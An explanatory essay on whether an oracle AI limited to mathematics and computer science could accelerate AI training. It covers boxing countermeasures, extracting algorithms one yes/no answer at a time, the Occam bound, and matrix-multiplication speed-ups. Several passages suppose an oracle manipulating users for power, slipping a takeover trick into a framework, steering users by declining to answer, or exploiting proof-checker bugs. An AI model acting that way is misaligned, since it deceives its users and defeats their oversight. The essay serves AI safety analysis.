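# Mathematical and Algorithmic Answers That Speed Up AI Development

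## An oracle confined to mathematics and computer science

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It has no robot arms, no bank account and no means of running commands on other machines, so it affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design as one way of handling machines that are far more intelligent than people and might have flawed goals.

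A restricted oracle is allowed to answer only questions in mathematics and computer science, not questions about biology, politics or particular people. Its users might ask whether a conjecture is true, request a proof, or ask for a faster way to sort, search or multiply. But AI systems consist of mathematics and algorithms, so a good answer about algorithms may also show how to build stronger AI for less money.

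General-purpose models now answer research-level questions in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Six weeks earlier, the company OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Almost all of them came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). This single-prompt format is close enough to a question and an answer that anyone can study the restriction on real cases.

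### Why abstract domains look safe

Mathematics is unusual in that a machine can check an answer, so people don't have to trust whoever produced it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one tool for doing this, Lean, a proof assistant from 2013. A user writes every definition and step of a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small trusted program at Lean's core accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic.

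Alpöge's proof is an extreme case, because it came as 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper, and nobody could have read it through. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in the shared library, where experts in number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was that same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted an inert copy of the file that malicious code in the source could not reach. For two of those checkers, there is also a mathematical proof that they never accept an invalid argument, provided that set theory itself is sound. Nobody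 needed to know who or what had written the 17 million lines, or why, which is a large advantage when users do not trust the oracle.

The method relies on proof checkers, which can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a few bugs turned up in Lean's trusted core and in other checkers within a short period. Some people wondered whether an AI agent told to prove something hard might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, calls the worry theoretical and has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

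A check also covers only what somebody has formalised. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers in OpenAI's release and found that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that they match is much less work than reading the proofs. The formal statement for one 199-page paper on prime numbers, for example, is nine lines long. But people have to do this checking, and the answers arrive quickly. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), a result used on average roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of the company's chatbot.

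The subject matter is also reassuring. A theorem about graphs doesn't describe a pathogen or a weapon, whereas an oracle for biology could output the genome of a virus. Codebreaking is the clear exception, since a fast enough method for factoring large numbers would break encryption that much of the internet relies on. Apart from codebreaking, it is hard to think of a theorem that someone could use directly to hurt people.

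A system that only solves mathematics problems also has no need to represent what humans believe, what they want or how they can be fooled. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give several reasons to be cautious about AI designs that contain such representations. The most obvious is that a system that knows little about people is less able to deceive them. But this benefit depends on how developers train the system. Claude learned from an enormous body of human writing, so allowing it only mathematics questions provides checkable answers and harmless subject matter but does not remove its knowledge of people.

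### Math oracles and STEM AI

The idea predates the models that now make it practical. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) described "math oracles", systems that answer questions only within mathematics. They saw a primitive form of these in computer algebra systems such as Mathematica, which differentiate, integrate and solve equations. These systems compute answers to particular questions, while theorem provers such as Lean establish that general statements hold. The two kinds of software developed largely separately, and Sarma and Hay proposed joining them as a concrete AI safety project, so that a theorem prover could guarantee that computed answers are correct.

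They expected math oracles to become powerful and useful for building more general AI systems. One protective use they had in mind was proving that parts of an AI's software behave as their designers specified. They warned that a flaw in the oracle would do little damage while people used it for mathematics alone, but that a larger AI system relying on it might exploit the flaw to give its users answers they could not verify.

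*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a broader scheme called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect the model's internal computations with transparency tools to make sure that none concerned anything outside those problems. STEM AI covers subjects that a restricted oracle would exclude, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, but its training is stricter because it limits what the model learns from as well as what people ask it.

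Hubinger does not claim that the scheme is safe by construction. The best possible solver of STEM problems would probably still acquire goals that conflict with people's. The hope is that a model will not reach that point if it never considers anything outside its sandbox, but Hubinger notes that such a model could create other models that do. Not modelling humans might make this easier to prevent, since representing an agent may push a system towards acting like one.

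Hubinger is torn about how useful such a system would be. Confining an advanced AI to STEM could massively limit its uses. But solving some purely technical problems, such as finding cures for major diseases, would bring huge rewards, and a group that won them might gain a lead large enough to allow careful work on more general systems.

Hubinger's last objection is that STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build, without improving anyone's understanding of how to make it safe. One of the main things people may want from a first advanced AI is help with aligning the second, that is, with making its goals match what people intend. STEM AI is poorly suited to this work because its safety depends on never modelling people, which alignment requires. Hubinger judges it the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot do alignment work at all. Hubinger suggests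 using it on projects that might assist alignment, such as emulating a human brain in software, but doubts that this would help much.

Hubinger only outlines the argument, without specifying which technology would speed up AI development or by how much. Narrowing the domain from all of STEM to mathematics and computer science rules out some candidates, such as new materials for chips, but leaves the algorithms. It also rules out most of the cures and inventions that made the bargain attractive. For the narrower oracle, "no alignment work at all" looks too strong, because proving that a piece of AI software meets its specification, as Sarma and Hay proposed, requires no model of people. But the oracle could not prove that an AI does what people want, because no one has stated that as a theorem. The imbalance therefore probably survives in a weaker form, with some help for safety and possibly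 a good deal more for training, depending on how useful the algorithms are.

### When a true answer is the hazard

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Machine checking a restricted oracle's answers does not remove this hazard, because it screens out only false answers. If anything, a certificate adds to the hazard, because an engineer can build on a certified result without doubting it.

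Of Bostrom's many subtypes, the development hazard fits best. In a development hazard, progress in some field of knowledge raises technological, organisational or economic capabilities, and those capabilities lead to harm. Bostrom's example is basic research in quantum and particle physics, which laid the theoretical foundations for the Manhattan Project. Many of the physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery, and their early papers did not mention weapons either. Abstract subject matter is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because we can infer little from it about what others may build from an answer, even if the answer's direct uses are harmless.

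Bostrom also distinguishes data hazards, where the detailed content creates the risk, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps others achieve it. An oracle might therefore speed up AI development by providing a full algorithm or much less, which may limit how much safer it can be made by shortening its answers.

The definition does not settle whether faster AI development is harmful. Someone who expects stronger AI to bring mostly medicine and wealth will count the speed-up as a benefit. Hubinger's objection also depends on the premise that the ability to build such systems outpaces the ability to align them. Both sides still need to know how large the speed-up is.

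Much of the writing on oracles concerns a different danger, manipulation. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an advanced oracle could guess each user's weaknesses and find arguments that would persuade that user to grant it power. Sarma and Hay list the usual countermeasures. Operators can lock the hardware away, deny the system any physical manipulators, run it inside a simulated world, or reset it after every question so that it cannot manipulate users over many conversations. They can also limit it to yes-or-no answers. A stricter design would release only a proof checker's verdict.

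All of these are precautions against a system with aims of its own. Except for the limits on output, they leave the information hazard untouched, because users receive a useful algorithm as the answer to their own request. A printed book of correct theorems and working algorithms from the next century would pose the same hazard, even though a book cannot flatter or scheme. A company that read its chapter on training neural networks might still train its next model for a fraction of the price.

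### What a training run costs

The size of that fraction depends on where the money goes. A language model is a program that contains a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and at every point the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For language models it is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 for that token, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30.

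A training run is the computation that adjusts the parameters to fit the data. It predicts a batch of text, measures the loss, calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and shifts all of them slightly. It repeats this cycle a great many times.

Nearly all the arithmetic in this cycle is matrix multiplication. A typical layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix (a grid of parameters) to produce a new list. If both lists hold 4,096 numbers, the matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, about 16.8 million. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and roughly one addition, so a single token requires nearly 34 million operations in this one layer. The layer's other work on the 4,096 results, such as setting the negative ones to zero, takes only thousands or tens of thousands of operations.

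The unit in this count is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on ordinary decimal numbers. For a standard model that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers estimate the cost of a whole run with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

The prediction uses two of the six FLOP, one to multiply and one to add. Calculating how the parameters should change takes the other four. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

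An improvement can cut the resources each operation uses, reduce the number of operations in a cycle, or reach the same loss with a smaller model or less text. Researchers compare these improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which each one cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It equals *C*(old) / *C*(new), where each *C* is the compute that a method needs to reach that level. If a change lets the run above reach its final loss with 3 × 10²² FLOP instead of 6 × 10²², the gain is 2. The developer could also keep spending 6 × 10²² FLOP and get a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10²³ under the old method. A developer in a race is likely to prefer the second option and use the improvement to train a stronger model.

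Suppose the restricted oracle works as its designers intended: every answer is true, the system has no aims of its own, and its users do what they like with what they learn. How large a compute-equivalent gain could its answers bring, and how much of that gain would need experiments that no oracle can perform? Could any rule about which questions people may ask, or how much of an answer they may see, limit the gain without losing most of the mathematics?

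## What yes-or-no answers and proofs can deliver

The shortest possible answer is one bit, a yes or no. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment theory group, explored how such a short answer could be useful in a dialogue on Arbital, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. In it, Alice keeps tightening the restrictions on an oracle as Bob finds holes in them. Alice locks the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link and three layers of simulation around the AI. Bob replies that the AI could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies is better for getting the world safely past advanced AI. Bob replies that an oracle with bad goals could use even that answer to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

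In Alice's last design, the AI gives no advice and only tries to prove a theorem that people chose beforehand. It looks for a proof from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation of mathematics, and passes what it finds to a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless.

Alice suggests asking the oracle whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, and adds that it could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob doesn't dispute this, but says that if MIRI had owned the oracle from the start, certain fields would be decades ahead while MIRI's own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Its researchers rarely spend more than about a week knowing exactly which theorem they want but not whether it follows from the axioms. Most of their work is thinking up the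 theorems. Alice then proposes that the oracle suggest theorems too, for instance by showing what an AI that builds trustworthy successors would look like. This worries Bob greatly, because an AI that outlines a framework for other AIs has many ways to influence their design, and could include a decision-theoretic trick that lets it take over.

The dialogue jumps from a single bit to a suggested theory, skipping two kinds of answer in between: an algorithm, and the proof itself, which never leaves Alice's verifier. Bob judges an answer by whether it would help save the world, but a company that wants a cheaper training run often knows exactly what it is looking for, which is the same loss for fewer FLOP. The same box might therefore help a lot with training even if it does little for alignment theory.

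Bob's "decades" have held up well. The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that if the proofs in OpenAI's October release held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades combined. The AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received. The "week or a month" is harder to judge because it is a guess based on one small institute's experience. But other people make a similar distinction between proving and posing. The mathematician Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that an automated system can now do the part of research that consists of solving hard problems far better than any human.

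### Two theorems and a training run

Bob's example is now a real case. Alpöge's proof was checked in a way close to Alice's procedure, with Lean's proof checkers as the verifier. Breitner counts 36 such checkers in a public collection that Lean's developers encourage. Unlike Alice, Alpöge released the whole proof, but for now that makes less difference than one might expect, because mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet have a readable account of why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

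A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not change a training run, because no step in training depends on how the prime numbers are spaced. Sophie Schmieg, who writes about cryptography, says in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that the proof means "nothing at all" for that field either, even though some encryption is built on large primes.

Part of the reason applies to any famous conjecture that experts already believed. A yes-or-no answer is useful to an engineer only if it changes what the engineer does next, and engineers who can measure a result often don't need a theorem to rely on it. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, and showed that it never errs if the generalised Riemann hypothesis (which Alpöge also proved) is true. Programmers could run the test without waiting for a proof of the hypothesis.

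Yudkowsky's own reaction in November 2026 was far more alarmed than Bob's shrug. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky was alarmed by the system that found the proof and the techniques that produced that system, while Bob was talking about the theorem. A developer who owns such a system has those techniques whatever its users ask.

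The proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November, is at least about computation. A matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) has determinant *ad* − *bc* and permanent *ad* + *bc*. For an *n* × *n* matrix, both are sums of the same *n*! products, except that half of the determinant's products carry a minus sign. Because of those signs, a computer can find a determinant in roughly *n*³ steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ.

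In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. In Valiant's terms, VP contains the polynomials that a reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP contains certain very large sums of such polynomials, and the permanent is one of the hardest things in it. A circuit counts as reasonably small if its size stays below some fixed power of *n*. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), gives the bound that Anthropic's paper proves: circuits for the permanent need a size of at least

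2^(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3)), for some constant *c* > 0.

With *c* = 1 and logarithms to base 2, this equals *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3). The exponent grows without limit, so no fixed power of *n* is enough, but it grows very slowly. For a matrix with a million rows, it is about 2.7.

No standard step of training computes a permanent, so this theorem doesn't alter the run either. It does rule out computing permanents quickly by rewriting each one as the determinant of a moderately larger matrix and then using the fast method for determinants. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the larger matrix would have to be bigger than any fixed power of *n*, so anyone working on this approach can stop.

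An impossibility result doesn't make existing methods faster, because it provides no new procedure to run. It can save research time, though, especially when the approach it rules out is closely related to training. Within days of the VP ≠ VNP result, OpenAI proved that arithmetic circuits for multiplying *n* × *n* matrices need at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which matches the exponent of the best known algorithm, as Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). A company with people looking for a lower exponent could now give them other work, or have them study circuits that work on individual bits, for which nobody has proved a similar bound.

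### What a proof adds to a verdict

Seeing a proof is often much more useful than knowing that one exists, because many proofs that something exists work by constructing it. For example, OpenAI's proof that matrix multiplication needs only about *n*^2.25 steps describes how to do the multiplication. A programmer couldn't implement the method from a "yes, such a method exists" alone.

Other proofs establish that an algorithm exists without providing it. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved one such theorem about graphs, which are networks of points and links. For a large family of graph properties, each property has a finite list of forbidden patterns, and a graph has the property exactly when it contains none of them. A computer can check for each pattern quickly, so every property in the family has a fast test. But the theorem does not supply the lists, so for many of these properties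 people knew that a fast test existed and could not write it down.

A designer who wants to hold back dangerous algorithms might therefore release only yes-or-no answers and withhold the proofs, but someone with enough of those answers can piece together an algorithm.

### An algorithm, one bit at a time

A program is a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose that users want one with a property they can state exactly, such as sorting any list of up to 1,000 numbers correctly within a certain number of steps. They will accept any 10,000-bit program with that property, and a shorter one can be padded to that length.

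1. Ask whether a 10,000-bit program with the property exists. If the answer is no, stop.
2. Ask whether one exists whose code begins with 0. If yes, write down 0. If no, write down 1, because a suitable program exists and its code must begin with something.
3. Ask whether one exists whose code begins with the bits written so far, followed by 0. Write down 0 or 1 by the same rule.
4. Repeat the previous step until all 10,000 bits are on paper.

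Suppose that 011 and 110 are the only three-bit programs with the property. The first question is whether a program with the property begins with 0, and the answer is yes. The second is whether one begins with 00. The answer is no, so one must begin with 01. The third is whether one begins with 010. The answer is no, so the program is 011.

The procedure takes 10,001 questions, each answered only yes or no. A commenter under Arbital's dialogue makes the same point to dispute the idea that it matters whether an oracle shows its solution. The commenter says users can ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1, and whether there is one that starts with 0.

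How much protection this leaves depends on the size of the thing that users want and on how fast they can ask.

| Object | Size in bits | At one question a second | At a thousand a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short program, about 1,250 characters | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 10 seconds |
| File of 125 megabytes | 1 billion | 31.7 years | 11.6 days |
| Parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model, 16 bits each | 160 billion | about 5,070 years | about 5 years |

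A slow oracle would protect trained models quite well because they are large. Algorithms are small enough that the central idea of a new optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes of the parameters) would fit easily into 1,250 characters. On hard problems, present systems are much slower than one question a second. OpenAI's results took about three hours on average, and at that rate 10,000 questions in a row would take 3.4 years.

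But the questions don't have to be asked one after another. Users can ask about each bit of the first suitable program in dictionary order, such as "Is bit 5,000 a 1?" They can write down all 10,000 such statements in advance, so Alice's rule about preset theorems does not stop them, although she would need 10,000 verifiers. These statements are harder to prove, however, because a proof has to show that no earlier program in dictionary order is suitable.

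Alice's verifier also complicates the basic procedure because it outputs 0 whenever the AI fails to deliver a proof, even if the statement is true. Users can guard against this by asking separately about 0 and 1 at each step and continuing only when the AI delivers a proof for one of them. This at most doubles the number of questions.

A subtler problem is that ZF may prove that a suitable program begins with 0 or with 1 without proving either case. Users can avoid this by asking whether there is a 10,000-bit program paired with a ZF proof, at most a million symbols long, that the program has the desired property. There are finitely many candidate pairs, and a computer can check each one. If a suitable pair exists, exhibiting it proves that it exists.

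If the oracle answers every question truthfully, it has no influence over which program the users get, because the step-by-step procedure always leads to the first suitable program in dictionary order. But if it can decline to answer, it can push users towards a program that begins with 1 by failing to prove that a suitable one begins with 0. The users still have a proof that their program has the property they asked for, but the proof covers only that property. A program that sorts correctly and also does something harmful would pass unless the users had ruled this out.

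So the procedure can deliver whatever users can specify. A faster version of a fixed calculation has a short, complete specification, but nobody has one for an AI that does what people want. Bob's complaint that the hard part is thinking up the theorem therefore applies much more strongly to alignment than to reducing computation, and the imbalance that worried Hubinger appears even when the oracle only answers yes or no.

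### Learning as a search for a program

What counts as a good model depends on data, so users can specify a training problem by including the data in the question: "Is there a program of at most *n* bits that, for each of these *m* inputs, produces the matching output within *T* steps?" The inputs might be emails and the outputs spam labels, but the question is still purely mathematical because both are encoded as strings of bits. If the oracle answers yes, users can extract the program bit by bit and get a trained model without using the usual six FLOP per parameter per token.

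They can also find the shortest program that fits. If a 10,000-bit program fits, they ask whether one of at most 5,000 bits does, then ask about 2,500 or 7,500 bits depending on the answer. Continuing to halve the range gives the exact minimum length after about 14 questions.

A program that fits old examples might have memorised them, so users need some reason to expect it to work on new ones. If the program is short enough, a counting argument gives them one. There are 2ⁿ programs of *n* bits. Call a program bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of new inputs wrong. A particular bad program gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and gets *m* independent examples all right with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad program at all fits the data is therefore below 2ⁿ · e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving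 for *m* gives what computer scientists call the Occam bound, after William of Ockham's preference for simple explanations:

*m* ≥ (*n* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a program length of *n* = 10,000 bits, an error rate of ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of δ = 0.001, *n* ln 2 is 6,931.5 and ln(1/δ) is 6.9. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 694,000 examples. The program's length accounts for nearly all of these, and raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent accounts for only 691. Including programs shorter than 10,000 bits adds about 69 more.

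The guarantee covers every program that fits, so it holds whichever one the oracle leads users to. But it doesn't limit where the errors fall. If an oracle with bad aims could influence the choice, it might prefer a program whose 1 per cent of errors all fall in the cases that matter most.

The bound rests on several assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from one source, and the new inputs must come from the same source. Users must fix the programming language and the length limit before they look at the data. Some program within the limit must also fit every example perfectly. This last condition is hard to meet for anything people write or say. For example, no program can predict the next word of a conversation every time, because several continuations are reasonable. Users could instead ask for a program that makes as few errors on the examples as possible. By the standard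 version of the argument, they would need about 35 million examples to know that its error rate on new inputs is within 0.01 of its rate on the data, fifty times as many as when a program fits perfectly.

Documents that quote and copy one another are not independent draws either. The calculation is best read as showing that learning from data can become a mathematical search with a meaningful answer. It gives little indication of how much text a language model needs. It also separates the work of searching for a good program from the need for examples, which training normally mixes together. An oracle could remove the work of searching, but the examples would still be needed.

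### What a fast algorithm for NP problems would do

Questions like "is there a short program that fits these data?" belong to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here it checks a program by running it on every example. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether P equals NP, so that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, is the most famous open question in computer science.

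The standard NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT, the task of deciding whether any choice of values makes a formula true. The formula consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". Programmers can translate any NP problem into SAT. To look for a proof of at most a million symbols, for example, they express a proof checker as a huge formula whose variables encode the proof, then check whether any values make the checker accept. A comment under the dialogue therefore treats Alice's box as equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor. Such a solver would also find short programs that fit data.

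If a restricted oracle gave its users a practical algorithm for SAT, that algorithm would replace the oracle, because they could then do the searching on their own machines. It is hard to think of a single algorithm that would do more for machine learning. Users would still need examples and would still need to know what they were looking for, but they could directly find the smallest program that fits a data set. Today's training instead adjusts billions of parameters in small steps and ends with whatever solution those steps reach.

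The word "practical" carries much of the weight here, as a result from October 2026 illustrates. Many theorists had believed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that solving SAT formulas with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm. Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026): apart from smaller factors, it is 2 raised to a multiple of

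*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*).

This running time eventually grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every fixed positive *c*. But with a million variables, logarithms to base 2 and a constant factor of 1, the exponent is 0.97*n*. Trying every possible assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, and older algorithms for three-variable clauses take about 2^(0.39*n*). On those assumptions, the new algorithm becomes faster than the older ones only when a formula has more variables than the observable universe has atoms.

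It also gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into SAT multiplies the number of variables too much. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods inside today's practical SAT solvers. Fortnow also asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. That is a fair question about what AI can do, but it is less relevant to cost, since a model that already exists may still have been enormously expensive to train.

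### Why cryptography suggests there is no such algorithm

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant connected learning with codebreaking. The connection is easiest to see with RSA, a widely used encryption method with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key that decrypts. An attacker can produce as many labelled examples as they want by choosing random numbers, encrypting each one with the public key, and labelling the result with the last bit of the original number.

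The owner's decryption program, with the private key inside it, is a short program that fits all the examples. For a typical key of 2,048 bits, the key and a few hundred bytes of instructions fit into 10,000 bits. By the Occam bound, 694,000 examples are enough that almost any program of that length that fits them all will also get the last bit right for 99 per cent of new messages. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who can reliably predict the last bit can recover whole messages.

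The attacker has all the information needed, and a laptop could generate it in minutes. The attacker must still find a program that fits it. If RSA is secure, no fast method can find such a program in general, and no fast algorithm solves every NP problem. Kearns and Valiant proved results of this kind for learning quite simple things, including short logical formulas and shallow networks of threshold units, a basic form of neural network.

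The argument depends on RSA or some similar scheme being secure, which nobody has proved. Events in 2026 have made people less comfortable with such assumptions. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP dropped from 97 to 95 per cent after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then rose to 96 after VP ≠ VNP was proved. 刘 (2026) reports in *从黎曼猜想证明到密码安全风险，AI距终极解密有多远* that Aaronson was also almost certain, from several reliable sources, that AI laboratories held at least one major unpublished result in cryptography, but knew of nothing specific that put current encryption in imminent danger.

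The same article describes the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy's scenarios for factoring, the problem that RSA relies on. An AI might prove that factoring is hard, which would strengthen the case that some learning problems are hard too. It might find a weakness that affects only certain keys, such as those built from two primes that are close together. Or it might find a method that counts as fast in theory, because its running time is a fixed power of the key's length, but the power is so high that no real computer could finish.

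If RSA is perfectly secure, Kearns and Valiant's argument rules out a fast method for learning *every* short program, including programs that cryptographers design to look random from outside. This still leaves room for faster AI development, because ordinary language is full of surface patterns, and existing models learn it well without a universal search algorithm. A restricted oracle could still give its users a training method that needs a tenth of the computation on text, even if that method could not break RSA.

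The limit also applies to the oracle. The oracle is a program running on a finite computer, so if no fast algorithm for NP exists, it will fail to answer some of the yes-or-no questions in the extraction procedure. Users can count on an answer only when the problem has structure that the oracle can exploit.

### "Optimal" algorithms that nobody can run

Computer scientists already have algorithms that are, in a precise sense, the best possible for these searches. Leonid Levin described one in 1973. It runs every possible program at once, giving a program of *l* bits about 2^(−*l*) of the computer's time, and checks whether each output solves the problem. If some program of *l* bits finds the solution in *t* steps, Levin's method finds one in about 2^*l* · *t* steps. The factor 2^*l* is constant for any given program, and theorists who study how running times grow usually ignore constants.

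The slowdown factor in Levin's method is too large to ignore in practice. For a program of 100 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰, and a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for each step of the original program. For 10,000 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰¹⁰. A bare "yes" to the question of whether P equals NP would give programmers no new algorithm, because if P does equal NP, Levin's method already solves every solvable SAT formula in polynomial time. The slowdown factor would still make it too slow to use.

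Marcus Hutter published a design in 2002 with a much smaller multiplier. Given any program that solves a well-defined problem, it searches all possible proofs for one that shows a different program computes the same results within a stated time. Meanwhile, it runs the best program it has found so far. It takes about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus some smaller terms and a fixed start-up time. That start-up time is enormous, because searching all proofs of up to 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, means examining about 10³⁰¹ candidates, and a formal proof about a real program is far longer.

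Hutter's method is hopelessly slow because it goes through proofs one by one, and an oracle that is good at finding proofs would take over that search. Its users could ask whether some program of at most 10,000 bits provably computes the same results as their present matrix code in half the steps. If the answer was yes, they could determine the program one bit per question, which would take under three hours at one answer a second. They would need no training data, because the proof covers every input.

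## Faster ways to do the same arithmetic

An exact speed-up is a program that provably computes the same results as a company's current matrix code, but with less computation. This is about the most convenient answer an oracle could give someone training a model. Engineers who change how a model learns normally have to train with the change to find out whether it makes the loss worse. If the new code provably returns the same numbers as the old code, the loss can't get worse, so they can skip that experiment. They still have to time the code on their own chips, but timing a matrix multiplication takes a fraction of a second.

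### Strassen's seven multiplications

The classic example concerns the smallest interesting case of matrix multiplication. Take one matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and another with rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product has rows

(*ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*) and (*ce* + *dg*, *cf* + *dh*).

This seems to need eight multiplications, one for each pair of letters. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to do it with seven:

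- P₁ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- P₂ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- P₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- P₄ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- P₅ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- P₆ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)
- P₇ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)

The top row of the product is then P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇ and P₃ + P₅. The bottom row is P₂ + P₄ and P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆.

Multiplying out the brackets proves the method correct. For instance, P₃ + P₅ is *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh*, and the *ah* terms cancel to leave *af* + *bh*. The other three entries work the same way, and a computer can check all four instantly.

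Strassen's formulas save one multiplication but need 14 extra additions and subtractions. This trade is worthwhile for large matrices because the formulas never swap the order of a product, so the letters can stand for whole blocks of a matrix as well as for single numbers. To multiply two large matrices, a program cuts each into four blocks and computes seven products of blocks. It computes each of those products in the same way, until the blocks are single numbers. For *n* × *n* matrices with *n* = 2^*k*, this takes *k* rounds and 7^*k* multiplications, which equals *n*^(log₂ 7), or about *n*^2.807. The ordinary method takes 8^*k*, which is *n*³.

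In the layer described earlier, the parameters form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. If a chip processes 4,096 tokens together, their lists of numbers form a second matrix of the same size. Multiplying the two matrices takes 68.7 billion multiplications with the ordinary method and 13.8 billion with Strassen's method applied for all 12 rounds.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary or complex numbers and could also be applied to blocks of larger matrices. An earlier Google DeepMind system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented a method for complex numbers that uses 48. Their system, also called AlphaEvolve, uses language models to rewrite a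 program repeatedly to raise its score.

To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a program can apply the 4 × 4 method at six levels of recursion, because 4⁶ = 4,096. This takes 48⁶ multiplications, about 12.2 billion, compared with 49⁶, about 13.8 billion, for Strassen's method. The ratio is (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.884, a saving of about 12 per cent.

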